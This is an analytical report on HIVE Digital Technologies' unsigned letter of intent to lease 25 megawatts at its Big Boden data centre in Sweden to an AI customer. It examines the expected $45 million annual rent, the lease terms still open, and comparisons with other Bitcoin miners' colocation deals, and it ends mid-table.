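# HIVE's expected $45 million a year from an AI data centre in Boden, Sweden

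## What HIVE announced and the terms needed to follow it

Big Boden is a 32-megawatt data centre in Boden, a town in northern Sweden. HIVE Digital Technologies, which earns most of its money by mining Bitcoin, operates the data centre in a building called Hangar 326 and plans to convert it for artificial intelligence. In November 2026 HIVE said renting the converted site to one customer could bring in about $45 million a year.

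The customer would be a Swedish technology company. HIVE has not named it and describes it only as investment-grade, meaning that credit agencies rate its risk of default as low. The lease would run for up to ten years and give the customer 25 megawatts of power for its computers, which HIVE expects to be enough for as many as 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 AI chips. The two companies have signed a non-binding letter of intent, which states the terms they expect to agree on. In November, after an earlier date for signing the lease had passed, they were still negotiating it.

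HIVE published its results for the three months to 30 September 2026 on Monday 9 November. Its chief executive, Aydin Kilic, discussed Boden on the earnings call, in which managers present the results to investors. According to Basis Desk's *HIVE Eyes $45M Annual Revenue from Sweden AI Data Center* (10 November 2026), the two sides had yet to settle the deposit, the conditions for ending the lease early and the final covenants (promises that bind a party for the life of a contract). Kilic said a lender's consultant had recently inspected the site, and that HIVE would seek project debt only once it had a signed lease. Management also said it cared more about getting good terms than about a quick headline.

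Basis Desk generates its articles with software, in this case from a report by the news site Decrypt, so its wording is two steps removed from the call. HIVE's own documents are a better source for the exact wording. The $45 million figure is better supported, because Kilic had already given it in August.

### How the figure became public

HIVE announced the letter of intent on 25 June 2026, a week after reporting that Boden's municipal council had approved HIVE's purchase of the building from Bodens Utvecklings AB. The announcement already included most of the terms. TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Lines Up Swedish AI Lease* listed the lease of up to ten years, the 25 megawatts, the 10,000 chips and the unnamed investment-grade customer, and added that the customer had picked the site after technical checks and visits. HIVE disclosed no expected revenue and said only that the project could produce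 "significant annual recurring revenue" if the parties reached a definitive agreement.

HIVE gave the $45 million figure with its next quarterly results. Earnings Whispers' *HIVE Digital Technologies Ltd. (HIVE) Earnings News* lists the release under Saturday 15 August 2026 and the call under Monday 17 August. HIVE's financial year ends on 31 March, so its documents call the quarter to June 2026 the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud* quotes Kilic as saying that the letter of intent "represents approximately $45 million of potential annual colocation revenue". The most important word in that statement is "potential", which headlines can easily omit.

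HIVE reports in US dollars. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE meldet für Q1 2027 einen Umsatz von 79,1 Millionen Dollar* (2026), the German edition of the August release, gives all amounts in that currency unless marked otherwise. Joseph Morton, covering the same results for the news site Mugglehead, also gave the Boden figure in US dollars. Some automated summaries of HIVE's calls give amounts in "CAD", or Canadian dollars, which are worth a good deal less.

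The November statement concerned the same building, the same letter and the same $45 million as the August one, so adding the two figures would count the same rent twice. The new information was that a lender's consultant had visited and that several terms remained open.

### Why an AI company would rent from a Bitcoin miner

HIVE was founded in 2017. Its shares trade in Toronto and on Nasdaq, and it runs sites in Canada, Sweden and Paraguay. Morningstar's *HIVE Digital Technologies Ltd* divides the company's revenue into two streams, digital-currency mining and high-performance computing (HPC). HPC is HIVE's name for its non-mining business, which is mostly AI computing.

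A Bitcoin miner runs specialised machines that make huge numbers of guesses at a valid answer to a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds one first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects newly issued coins. The miner cannot set the price of those coins, and its largest running cost is usually electricity. In its latest quarter, HIVE produced 1,070 bitcoin, 49% more than a year earlier, but Basis Desk's *HIVE Q3 Bitcoin Revenue Drops to $76M Despite 49% Output Rise* (2026) reported that mining revenue fell 7.4% to $76 million because the average price HIVE captured had dropped from $114,382 to $71,003 per coin. Electricity for the quarter cost $45.6 million, or 60% of mining revenue. A tenant on a long lease would pay the same rent regardless of Bitcoin's price.

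A miner already has much of what the tenant needs, including a grid connection that can power AI chips, which use a lot of electricity, a building, and people who know how to keep thousands of hot machines running. HIVE has been in Boden since 2018. It first used graphics processing units (GPUs) there, the type of chip that now does most AI work, to mine Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, until Ethereum's network stopped using mining.

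HIVE's main selling point is speed of construction. Datacenter Forum (2025) reported in October HIVE's claim that converting an existing site typically takes nine months, compared with three years for building on empty land. HIVE made that claim about a Boden project with 2,000 Nvidia chips, a fifth of the number it now plans for Big Boden, so nine months is a sales estimate for a smaller project.

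HIVE's local standing also mattered, because the council had to approve the purchase of the building. In Boden Municipality's *Green light for continued AI investment in Boden* (2026), Johanna Thörnblad, who manages HIVE's Swedish subsidiary, pointed to its support for Boden Hockey and other local associations. w.media's *HIVE Digital Technologies to acquire Boden Data Center in Sweden* put HIVE's investment in the Boden region over eight years at more than 960 million Swedish kronor, or about $100 million. That sum includes renewable energy purchases and payments to local contractors. It measures how much business HIVE has done in the area and is a poor guide to the building's value.

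A cryptocurrency mine needs more reliable power and cooling to become an AI data centre. If the power fails for an hour, a miner loses an hour's coins, but a company training an AI model can lose work in progress, and one that sells AI services leaves customers waiting. The data-centre industry grades sites by how well they cope with such failures. A Tier I site has no backup paths for power and cooling, while engineers can maintain a Tier III site without shutting it down. In October 2025, HIVE described an upgrade from Tier I to Tier III. The conversion at Big Boden would cost about $200 million.

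### Colocation and GPU cloud

HIVE sells AI computing in two ways, colocation and GPU cloud, and the Boden plan belongs to the one it talks about less. In colocation, a data centre's owner rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. In a GPU cloud, the provider owns the chips and rents out their use. HIVE's subsidiary BUZZ HPC runs its GPU cloud.

For comparison, The Block's *Bitcoin miner HIVE inks five-year $350 million AI cloud contract* (2026) described an August 2026 deal worth $70 million a year. HIVE supplies and owns the equipment, which will cost it about $185 million. The customer pays a deposit of roughly $35 million, a tenth of the contract's value, and HIVE covers the rest of the equipment cost with a bond it issued in June and equipment loans. The machines will be in a facility in Merritt, British Columbia, owned by Bell AI Fabric, the AI infrastructure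 business of the telecoms company Bell Canada.

Boden would reverse this arrangement by putting a customer's machines in HIVE's building. The customer would pay for the 10,000 chips and carry the risk that newer ones make them obsolete before the ten years are up. HIVE would pay for the conversion and be left with a building and a grid connection that should outlast several generations of chips. HIVE would also depend heavily on one tenant, so the deposit and the conditions for leaving early are worth negotiating over.

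### IT load

Big Boden's 32 megawatts is the power available to the whole site, while the 25 megawatts in the letter of intent is the IT load, the power available to the computers themselves. A data centre's revenue comes from the computers, but the site also needs electricity for other things, mostly cooling, and loses some in transformers and cables.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total power divided by its IT load. Big Boden's PUE would be 32 ÷ 25 = 1.28 if the site and its computers both drew their maximum power. The other 7 megawatts would run the rest of the site.

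Cooling matters more here than it did for the mine. HIVE is designing the site around the GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia system that holds 72 of the chips in a single rack, and expects each rack to draw up to 150 kilowatts. It plans to pipe liquid directly to the chips and cool the remaining parts with air.

The right figure for comparing the $45 million with rents elsewhere is 25 megawatts, because the customer would be renting the computing power.

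### Annualised revenue

Companies that sell computing often quote annualised revenue, or ARR, which is the revenue they would earn in a full year at a given rate. By this method, a café that takes $1,000 on a busy Saturday could claim $365,000 in annualised revenue, even if it had no customers from Monday to Friday.

HIVE calculates its figure from current daily, weekly or quarterly revenue. In August its GPU cloud was earning about $97,000 a day, or roughly $35 million over 365 days. The company warns, as Pulse 2.0 noted, that cancellations, discounts and service downgrades can make actual revenue differ from the projection.

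The larger difficulty is that HIVE uses annualised figures for business at very different stages. Kilic's August statement included a "pipeline" of about $155 million a year, broken down below.

| Part of the August 2026 pipeline | Annualised revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cloud in operation | about $35 million | customers were paying |
| GPU cloud for Bell AI Fabric and the AI company Cohere | about $75 million | under contract, service not yet started |
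| Colocation at Big Boden | about $45 million | letter of intent only |

HIVE was receiving less than a quarter of the total at the time. Kilic then presented the pipeline as a path towards a year-end target for the GPU cloud, but any colocation rent from Boden cannot count towards that target because it is not GPU cloud revenue. By November HIVE had raised its contracted GPU cloud figure to $185 million, and Basis Desk reported that $40 million of this was in operation.

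The $45 million is a forecast of a full year's revenue at Big Boden, an average of $3.75 million a month, under a lease that nobody has signed. No AI customer has yet paid rent there, whereas HIVE can estimate annual revenue from its working GPU cloud by multiplying an actual day's revenue. HIVE would have to cover its running costs and loan payments out of the $45 million before it made any profit.

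### Letter of intent and definitive lease

HIVE's letter of intent is roughly like an accepted offer on a house in England. The seller can still back out until the two sides exchange contracts, even if the buyer has already paid for a survey. The definitive lease, the binding contract that would replace the letter, corresponds to that exchange.

Investors have confused the nonbinding letter with a signed lease from the beginning. Within days of the June announcement, Simply Wall St reported in *HIVE Digital Technologies (TSX:HIVE) Signs 10 Year Sweden Lease* that HIVE had signed a ten-year lease, but it had signed a nonbinding letter about a lease of *up to* ten years. Multiplying $45 million by ten to get a $450 million contract would repeat both mistakes, since there is no contract and the term could be shorter.

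The letter is still useful evidence, because a customer that has spent time and money sending engineers to northern Sweden and completing technical checks is probably serious. But that spending is small compared with a decade of rent, and the customer could abandon the plan with little loss if it found a better site or decided it needed fewer chips. HIVE also remains free to hold out for better terms.

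### From the announcement to the first rent payment

Four things have to happen before HIVE collects any rent, roughly in this order:

1. HIVE and the customer sign a definitive lease that fixes the rent, the deposit and the conditions for ending it early.
2. HIVE raises the money for the conversion, including the debt that it intends to seek only after signing.
3. Contractors convert the building to carry 25 megawatts of liquid-cooled computers.
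4. The customer installs its chips, and rent begins on the date set in the lease.

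## Turning the letter of intent into a binding lease

The June letter sets the size of the deal but leaves most of the financial terms open. In November, HIVE and the Swedish company were still negotiating what each would owe if the deal went wrong.

### What the letter commits each side to

TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Lines Up Swedish AI Lease as It Seeks $100 Million* (2026) lists the terms that HIVE made public on 25 June. The engineering terms are fairly exact, at 25 megawatts of IT load and up to 150 kilowatts per rack. The commercial terms are loose. The lease would run for "up to" ten years, which sets no minimum, and the article mentions no rent, deposit, opening date or deadline for signing. Because the letter is nonbinding, HIVE could not claim lost rent if the customer withdrew, and the customer could not require HIVE to provide the building.

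Some letters of intent bind the parties on a few points while they negotiate the rest. Arctic Core (2025), which planned a 2-megawatt site at Kautokeino in northern Norway, signed a partly binding letter with an American blockchain company in April 2025. The letter gave the partner exclusivity until June to inspect the site and settle the structure of a joint venture. It also set out a term of "5 + 5" years and a rent with a fixed base plus a part that varied with power use. TheEnergyMag mentions no exclusivity period for Boden, so investors cannot tell whether HIVE may talk to other tenants in the meantime.

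HIVE settled its right to offer the building before the letter of intent. HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) announced on 18 June that the municipal council had approved the purchase. Until then HIVE had been a long-term tenant, and an AI customer would have been a subtenant, dependent on HIVE's lease staying in force. An owner can sign a ten-year lease without a landlord's consent and can offer the building to a lender as security.

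### The date that passed

On 17 August, Kilic said twice in the prepared part of the earnings call that HIVE hoped to announce the lease before the end of September, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He was more careful when Mike Grondahl, an analyst at Northland, asked whether anything significant remained to be done. He declined to give an exact date and said he would love to give an update "sometime in September". He said a draft had gone back and forth and the remaining work was fine-tuning. HIVE was also talking to two lenders.

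The two companies had not signed a lease by the end of September, and on 10 November Basis Desk still listed the deposit, termination terms and covenants as open. These are major terms to leave open after a summer of fine-tuning, because they decide who loses money if the tenant leaves or the building is late. Kilic may have been too optimistic in August, or the lenders may have reopened clauses that the two companies had thought settled. The second explanation would fit his remark that HIVE wanted to shape the lease around the loan.

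HIVE had not legally committed to the September date. Its August call opened with the usual warning that forward-looking statements may prove wrong and that the company accepts no duty to update them unless the law requires it. Simply Wall St treated the lease as signed in June, so anyone relying on it would not have known about the September date.

### How long the tenant must stay

A lender will read the lease as closely as HIVE and the customer do, because the rent would repay the loan. Kilic said in August that HIVE hoped favourable terms would earn its bonds an investment-grade rating, which would mean a lower interest rate than riskier "high-yield" bonds carry.

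The length of the lease matters most to all three. HIVE wants the longest commitment it can get, to recover the cost of the conversion and because, as Kilic told analysts, investors reward companies for the total value of long fixed agreements. He gave 15 years as an example. Ten years would be short compared with the 16 that Bitdeer, another Bitcoin miner, has signed for at its converted mining site in Tydal, Norway.

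The tenant has reason to want a shorter lease. HIVE writes off its own AI chips over four years, so a company that installs GB300s at Boden may want to replace them well before the tenth year, and it might prefer to put the new equipment in a different building. A common compromise is a shorter term with an option to renew, as in the Kautokeino letter. Five years with an option on five more would fit HIVE's phrase "up to 10 years", but a cautious lender would count only the first five.

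To a lender, a ten-year lease that the tenant can end after four years is close to a four-year lease. The rent of $45 million a year, before HIVE pays running costs, interest or tax, would compare with the cost of the conversion as follows.

| Tenant leaves after | Rent collected | Against the $200 million conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $90 million | $110 million short |
| 4 years | $180 million | $20 million short |
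| 5 years | $225 million | $25 million over |
| 10 years | $450 million | $250 million over |

HIVE would still own a converted building, and might find another tenant quickly if demand stayed strong. But tenants tend to leave when computing capacity is cheap and plentiful, which is also when new ones are harder to find.

A landlord therefore asks for a lease that the tenant cannot end early, or for a termination fee that starts high and falls as the tenant pays rent. The tenant will accept some fee for leaving by choice, but will want to leave without paying one if HIVE cannot keep the power and cooling running. Lenders usually want the fee to cover whatever HIVE still owes them. They also ask for notice of any serious fault and time to fix it themselves before the tenant may leave, because they could otherwise lose the rent through the landlord's carelessness.

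### Deposits and guarantees

A landlord can keep the deposit if the tenant fails to pay. HIVE has recently been both landlord and tenant under such clauses, and the two cases suggest very different deposits for Boden.

HIVE, as the supplier, obtained a deposit of 10% of the contract's value on its August GPU cloud deal. A deposit of 10% of ten years' rent at Boden would be $45 million, which is a full year's rent and more than a fifth of the cost of the conversion. HIVE also rents colocation space from Bell AI Fabric in Canada, and Kilic described its deposits there as "single-digit millions". A deposit of $9 million, near the top of that range, would cover less than two and a half months of rent at Boden.

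The Bell arrangement is the closer match because Boden would also be colocation. A tenant with a strong credit rating can argue for a very small deposit. HIVE would answer that the August customer, which it says is also investment-grade, still put down a tenth. But that customer's money helps HIVE buy chips, whereas the Boden tenant will have to buy its own. A deposit between the two figures seems more likely than one that matches either.

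The strength of the tenant's promise also depends on which company signs the lease. Large groups often sign through subsidiaries that own little, and a credit rating applies only to a particular company or debt. If a subsidiary signs at Boden, the "investment-grade customer" could be a parent that owes HIVE nothing. HIVE and its lender will therefore want a parent guarantee, under which the rated company pays whatever the subsidiary does not.

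The tenant has a similar worry about HIVE. Frank Holmes, HIVE's executive chairman, said in August that HIVE was buying the Boden property through a separate entity. As landlord, that entity may have few assets besides the building, so the tenant may ask HIVE itself to guarantee that the conversion gets finished. The tenant will probably also want the lender to promise in writing that the lease will survive if HIVE defaults on the loan and the lender takes the building. HIVE's dispute with the Swedish tax agency is another reason for the tenant to seek these protections.

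HIVE has described the customer in slightly different ways. In June it referred to a Swedish technology company. In August Kilic spoke of "an investment-grade Swedish offtaker as well as a telco company" (an offtaker is a customer that commits to take a supplier's output). He could have meant one company that is also a telecoms operator, or two companies. If there are two, it matters which would owe the rent.

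### What happens if the building is late

Rent normally starts when the landlord hands over working space, so each month of delay would postpone $3.75 million of HIVE's income. The tenant could lose much more if its chips sat unused in the meantime. At the price HIVE is paying for the roughly 2,000 GB300 chips in its August cloud deal, including networking, 10,000 would cost about $900 million. Depreciated over four years, as HIVE does with its own chips, they would lose about $19 million in value a month, five times the rent.

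Delivery clauses are hard to settle because a delay would lose the tenant much more than it pays in rent. The usual remedy for lateness is free rent, perhaps a day for each day of delay. At Boden that would cover about a fifth of the tenant's loss, so the tenant could reasonably ask for cash penalties as well, and for the right to cancel after a final date. It can partly protect itself by ordering chips late, but then the hall may be ready before the chips arrive.

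HIVE will want a cap on the penalties and extra time for delays it does not control, such as a late transformer or slow work by the grid operator. A lender will mainly worry that the loan will fall due before the rent begins, so it will look for a long gap between the planned opening and the date when the tenant can cancel. It will also want a building contract that passes most of the penalties on to the contractor.

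HIVE treated timing as a selling point in its Canadian deals. Kilic said a firm shipping date was critical for the client and that the data centre there was ready. The Boden data centre has yet to be built.

### What the rent covers

In a take-or-pay lease, the tenant pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. If the Boden tenant filled only 15 of its 25 megawatts in the first year, it would still owe $3.75 million a month under take-or-pay, compared with $2.25 million if the rent depended on use. HIVE and its lender will want take-or-pay from the first day. The tenant may ask for a ramp, with rent rising in steps as its racks arrive, which would keep first-year revenue below $45 million even if everything went to plan.

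Electricity could change the figures just as much. Big Boden would use about 280,000 megawatt-hours a year if it drew its full 32 megawatts continuously. Kilic's August presentation used five cents a kilowatt-hour as an illustrative power cost for Bitcoin mining. At that price, the site's electricity bill would be about $14 million a year, and each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add $2.8 million.

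HIVE keeps the $45 million and carries no risk from power prices if the tenant pays for power on top of its rent. If the rent includes power, almost a third of it goes to the electricity supplier, and HIVE loses money whenever power prices rise faster than the rent. Holmes said the building came with long-term power contracts, which would make including power in the rent less risky, at least until those contracts end. Kilic quoted the rate in dollars per kilowatt per month, the usual American form. Leases priced that way generally charge electricity separately, but he did not say that the Boden lease would.

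Even a lease that passes on the power bill has to settle who pays for the 7 megawatts that never reach the computers. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that power would cost about $3 million a year. Tenants often ask for a ceiling on PUE, so that the landlord pays for the extra power if the cooling is less efficient than planned.

A ten-year lease also needs a rule for rent increases. If the rent stayed flat and prices rose 2% a year, the $45 million paid in the tenth year would be worth about $38 million in first-year money. If the rent rose 2% a year instead, it would reach almost $54 million in the tenth year, and the ten-year total would be about $493 million rather than $450 million. Landlords like increases fixed in advance, and lenders like them even more, because loan payments usually stay level while the income that covers them grows. A tenant may prefer increases tied to inflation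 with an upper limit.

HIVE gives the figure in dollars, but the tenant and many of the building's costs are Swedish. If the lease sets the rent in kronor, the dollar figure will move with the exchange rate, and anyone lending to HIVE in dollars will want it to insure against that risk.

### HIVE's reasons to wait, and an investor's reasons to doubt

Management argues that good terms matter more than a quick announcement, and the arithmetic supports this fairly well. On $100 million of debt, an interest rate two percentage points lower would save $2 million a year. Over ten years, that would total up to $20 million, or about five months of rent, though the saving would shrink as HIVE repaid the loan. A weak termination clause could cost far more than that in a single bad year. The terms would also affect HIVE long after investors stopped caring when the lease was announced.

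HIVE also has some record of closing deals. It told investors that the notes it sold in April and June would help it win long GPU cloud contracts, and it has since signed two, one for three years worth $225 million and the five-year one worth $350 million. It has less of a record with colocation leases like the one proposed at Boden, and all of its AI revenue in the June quarter came from GPU cloud.

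The missed September date is a modest warning by itself, since property negotiations often run late. The list of open terms is more troubling, because it sounds longer and more basic than it did in August. The customer presumably wants its computers running by some date, so each month without a lease also gives it more reason to look at other sites.

HIVE has had strong reasons to publicise the deal early. It announced the letter on the same day that it set out to sell $100 million of notes, and the sale eventually raised $130 million. In August Kilic told investors that comparable companies with colocation leases traded at almost 11 times revenue, and he included Boden in his case that HIVE's shares were too cheap. HIVE gained from the announcement before the customer had committed to anything, but this doesn't suggest bad faith, and a company selling securities would be criticised for keeping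 such a letter quiet. A signed lease would probably help the share price too, so HIVE is unlikely to have one that it hasn't announced.

An earlier plan for Boden also seems to have slipped. w.media's *HIVE Digital upgrades AI Cloud infrastructure in Sweden* (2025) reported that construction for HIVE's 2,000-chip project there would begin in the last quarter of 2025. In August 2026 Kilic still listed both of HIVE's Boden sites among those the company would develop over the next two years. The 2025 plan may have been for the smaller site, so the apparent delay is weak evidence about this lease, but it is a reason to treat HIVE's dates as targets it may miss.

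HIVE has not named the customer, so outsiders cannot check its credit rating, which is much of the reason to believe that ten years of rent would be paid. An unnamed customer does not mean that a deal isn't real, since HIVE also withheld the name of the "global technology giant" behind its $350 million contract, and that contract was signed.

### Reading the announcement of a signed lease

Kilic said that HIVE would disclose the lease's length and total value once it had a definitive agreement. Dividing the total by the number of years gives the average annual rent, which should be close to the expected $45 million, or slightly higher if the rent rises each year. A much higher average may mean that the total includes electricity.

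Even a binding lease may let one side withdraw if a condition isn't met, such as HIVE raising the money for the conversion by a certain date. HIVE plans to borrow only after signing, so such a condition is quite likely, and the rent would remain uncertain until HIVE met it.

The most important detail is whether the lease's stated length includes renewal options. HIVE could describe a five-year lease with an option to renew for five more as worth up to $450 million over ten years, though the tenant would have committed to only $225 million.

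## Checking the $45 million against power, chips and market rents

The expected revenue at Boden converts in two steps to dollars per kilowatt of IT load a month, the unit Kilic used on the August call:

- $45 million ÷ 25 megawatts = $1.8 million per megawatt a year
- $1.8 million ÷ 1,000 kilowatts ÷ 12 months = $150 per kilowatt a month

The monthly rate works out to exactly $150, and negotiated rates are seldom so round. HIVE probably started with that rate and multiplied it by the size of the site, so the $45 million may reflect what HIVE thinks the space is worth more than what the customer has agreed to pay.

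Both inputs are also approximate. HIVE says "approximately" $45 million, and the letter of intent covers "about" 25 megawatts. If revenue were between $43 million and $47 million and the IT load between 24 and 26 megawatts, the rent could be anywhere from $138 to $163 per kilowatt per month.

A common mistake is to divide by the site's full 32 megawatts, which gives $117 and makes the rent look cheap.

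### Rent per chip

At $45 million a year for 10,000 chips, the tenant would pay $4,500 a year to house each chip, or about 51 cents an hour.

Twenty-five megawatts is enough to run 10,000 chips, as this calculation requires. Each GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so 10,000 chips need 139 racks. At the maximum of 150 kilowatts per rack that TheEnergyMag reported, those racks would draw just under 21 megawatts. The remaining 4 megawatts or so could power storage and network switches, or give the tenant spare capacity.

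HIVE's Canadian operations give a rough second check. TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Signs $220M AI Cloud Deal With Bell, Cohere* reported that BUZZ HPC had secured 5 megawatts of IT power at Bell's Merritt data centre by March 2026. HIVE later agreed to install 2,304 Nvidia chips there for the AI company Cohere. If those chips use that 5 megawatts, each has about 2.2 kilowatts available, compared with 2.5 at Boden.

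The rent per chip is less reliable than the rent per kilowatt, because 10,000 chips is the maximum HIVE expects the building to support. The same $45 million a year for 25 megawatts would work out to 64 cents an hour per chip if the tenant installed 8,000 chips, and 43 cents if it installed 166 racks, or almost 12,000 chips.

### Why HIVE's GPU cloud earns more per chip

HIVE has signed two large GPU cloud contracts in 2026, both for machines at Merritt. Under the first, a three-year contract announced in June, HIVE supplies computing to Cohere through Bell AI Fabric. HIVE initially valued it at $220 million, and TheEnergyMag put it at $225 million in August, or $75 million a year. The second is the five-year, $350 million contract from August.

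Together they would bring in $145 million a year. That figure plus the $40 million in revenue from GPU cloud services already operating equals the $185 million that HIVE reported as contracted in November, so the $185 million includes no rent from Boden.

The Block and w.media's *HIVE's BUZZ HPC secures five-year, US$ 350 million AI infrastructure deal* (2026) both give 2,016 chips for the second cluster, while the figure given on the August call was 2,088. The difference is one 72-chip rack, which may be a spare. The table uses the larger number.

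| | Bell AI Fabric and Cohere | August customer | Big Boden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,304 GB200 | 2,088 GB300 | up to 10,000 GB300 |
| Length | 3 years | 5 years | up to 10 years |
| Revenue a year | $75 million | $70 million | $45 million |
| Revenue per chip a year | $32,600 | $33,500 | $4,500 |
| Revenue per chip an hour | $3.72 | $3.83 | $0.51 |
| Equipment cost per chip | about $70,000 | about $88,600 | paid by the tenant |
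| Who buys the chips | HIVE | HIVE | the tenant |

With 2,016 chips, the August contract would bring in $3.96 per chip an hour and the equipment would cost about $91,800 per chip.

HIVE would earn more than seven times as much per chip from the August contract as from Boden, mainly because it has to buy the chips for the August contract itself. HIVE put the total cost of that cluster at about $185 million. At the same cost per chip, the Boden tenant would pay nearly $890 million for 10,000 chips, more than four times the estimated cost of converting the building.

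The Cohere equipment seems to have cost less per chip. Sterling (2026), in *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Borrows $129 Million Against a $225 Million AI Contract*, reported that a HIVE subsidiary had taken out a loan to buy the chips for the Cohere contract. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Secures Approximately $129 Million at 9.0% Fixed-Rate Financing* (2026) puts the loan at 80% of the project's cost, which implies a total of about $161 million, or $70,000 per chip. A lower price is to be expected, because the GB200 is an earlier model than the GB300. Even at that price, 10,000 chips would cost $700 million.

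A rough breakdown of the $3.83 shows how much of it goes on equipment:

| Part of the hourly price | Amount per chip |
|---|---|
| Equipment, written off over four years | $2.53 |
| Space in a data centre, at Boden's expected rent | $0.51 |
| Electricity, at five cents a kilowatt-hour | $0.16 |
| Left for interest, staff, software and profit | $0.63 |

HIVE rents its space at Merritt from Bell and has not said what it pays, so the second row uses the Boden figure. The electricity row is based on the assumption that each chip needs the same 3.2 kilowatts of total site power as at Boden. In the fifth year of the contract HIVE will have written off the equipment, so more of the price will be profit. HIVE also keeps the machines when the contract ends, which w.media presented as an important advantage. The machines may still earn something by then, but customers will pay less for five-year-old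 chips if newer ones do the same work with less electricity.

Colocation looks much better when revenue is compared with HIVE's upfront spending. The August contract should bring in $1.89 for each dollar of equipment over five years. Boden would bring in $1.13 for each dollar of conversion cost over five years and $2.25 over ten, and most of the building would still be usable. These figures exclude running costs and loan payments, which are higher for a GPU cloud.

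At the prices above, housing, powering and writing off each chip would cost the tenant about $3.20 an hour. Rent is only 16% of that, so raising it by a tenth would increase the total by less than 2%. The tenant could therefore afford to pay somewhat more for a building that is ready sooner, though it will still compare HIVE's price with those of other landlords.

### HIVE's estimates for its other sites

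HIVE has also estimated colocation revenue in New Brunswick, Canada, at about $85 million a year from 50 megawatts. That is $1.7 million per megawatt a year, or $142 per kilowatt a month, 6% less than at Boden.

HIVE has a much larger 240-megawatt site in the Toronto area. The site would earn $408 million a year at New Brunswick's rate per megawatt, or $432 million at Boden's.

These calculations assume that the 50 and 240 megawatts are IT load, which seems likely. In a statement on the August contract, quoted by w.media, Holmes said HIVE had about 400 megawatts in Canada for Tier III development. The two sites total 290 megawatts, and the difference of about 110 is roughly what cooling and losses would use. If the 50 megawatts were instead the New Brunswick site's total power, its rent per kilowatt of IT load would be well above Boden's.

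The similar rates suggest that HIVE applies roughly the same price to all its possible colocation sites. They are weak evidence that customers will pay that price, since HIVE made all the estimates.

### What tenants pay other miners

Signed leases are better evidence. Several companies that mined Bitcoin or hosted other miners' machines leased space to AI companies in 2025, and they announced each contract's IT load, length and total value. Dividing the value by the number of years gives the average yearly rent.

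| Landlord and site | IT load | Length | Average rent a year | Average rent per kilowatt a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Mining, Barber Lake, Texas | 168 MW | 10 years | $300 million | $149 |
| Applied Digital, Ellendale, North Dakota | 250 MW | about 15 years | $467 million | $156 |
| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW | 15 years | $467 million | $159 |
| TeraWulf joint venture, Abernathy, Texas | 168 MW | 25 years | $380 million | $188 |
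| HIVE, Big Boden (unsigned) | 25 MW | up to 10 years | $45 million | $150 |

The Cipher lease is the closest match in length, and its average rent is within about a dollar of Boden's. All figures are for the leases as first announced, and some landlords have since added capacity.

The Block listed the Hut 8 and TeraWulf deals alongside Microsoft's $9.7 billion contract with IREN, another miner. IREN's contract doesn't belong in the table because it is for cloud computing. IREN supplies the chips, so its revenue per kilowatt would be several times higher than any landlord's.

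Dividing by a site's total power is misleading here too. Hut 8's results for the second quarter of 2026, *Power-first execution model compounds across the Company's first two AI data center campuses*, give River Bend's capacity as 330 megawatts, which is the power the utility supplies to the whole campus. Dividing the rent by that figure gives $118 per kilowatt, almost the same as the $117 from the same mistake at Boden.

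### Adjusting for rent increases

The longest lease in the table has the highest average rent, and yearly increases probably explain much of that. A rent that rises 3% a year doubles in about 24 years, so increases raise the average much more over a 25-year lease than over a 10-year one.

One way to remove this distortion is to assume that every rent rises by 3% a year and work backwards from the total to the first year's rent. For the Cipher lease, ten years of rent would add up to 11.46 times the first year's rent. Dividing the $3 billion total by 11.46 gives about $262 million for the first year, or $130 per kilowatt a month.

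The same method gives $126 for Applied Digital, $128 for Hut 8 and $129 for TeraWulf. The actual increases may differ from 3%, but on this assumption the four leases have almost the same price, despite the wide range of averages in the table.

How Boden's rent compares with the other four depends on whether HIVE's $45 million a year is a ten-year average or the first year's rent. If it is the average and the rent rises 3% a year, the first year's rent would be about $39 million, or $131 per kilowatt a month, in line with the other four. If it is the first year's rent, Boden would start about 15% above them. With the same 3% increases, its ten-year total would be $516 million instead of $450 million, and its rent would average $172 per kilowatt a month.

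Kilic called the $45 million "annual colocation revenue" without saying whether he meant the first year or an average over several years. The average seems slightly more likely, because a company trying to attract investors would have little reason to quote only the first year if later years were higher. HIVE may also have planned for a flat rent, which would make the two figures the same.

### How far the American leases apply to Boden

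The American leases are six to ten times the size of the one HIVE is negotiating. A tenant taking 250 megawatts can usually bargain for a lower price per kilowatt than one taking 25, because the landlord spreads its design, staff and legal costs over more capacity. That would support a slightly higher rent per kilowatt at Boden.

The four leases are also not fully independent, because Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs computing clusters for AI developers, is the tenant in three of them. Google agreed to cover some of Fluidstack's obligations, which reassured lenders. The table is therefore better evidence of what one tenant with a very strong backer will pay than of rents across the market.

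Boden's location could raise or lower its rent. Northern Sweden has cheap renewable power and cold air, which reduce the tenant's other costs, so it may be willing to pay more rent. But Boden is a long way from Europe's largest cities, which matters little for training an AI model but more for answering users' questions quickly. The customer is a Swedish company and may value having its computers in Sweden, which would narrow its choice of landlords.

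Average rents for London or Frankfurt are a poor comparison for Boden. Property firms often base these averages on customers that need only a few hundred kilowatts, and small customers pay more per kilowatt. Both cities are also short of grid connections, so a rent at Boden well below a published average for Frankfurt would not show that HIVE had accepted a bad price.

The American rents date from 2025, and prices may have moved since then. There was still demand in the summer of 2026, when Hut 8 signed a second lease at Beacon Point, its other AI campus. Much of the rent in the table is still to come. Hut 8 expects to hand over the first hall at River Bend in the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after signing, and its directly owned colocation business earned only $1.3 million in the second quarter of 2026. The leases are good evidence of what tenants have promised to pay,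 but it is too early to know how much landlords will collect over 10 or 15 years.

### Electricity, unused space and phased opening

The comparison so far assumes the tenant pays for electricity on top of rent and takes all 25 megawatts from the first day. The next table changes one assumption at a time. It uses five cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity and assumes the site draws full power all year, which slightly overstates the bill.

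| Assumption | First-year rent | Left after any electricity HIVE pays for | Comparable rent per kilowatt a month |
|---|---|---|---|
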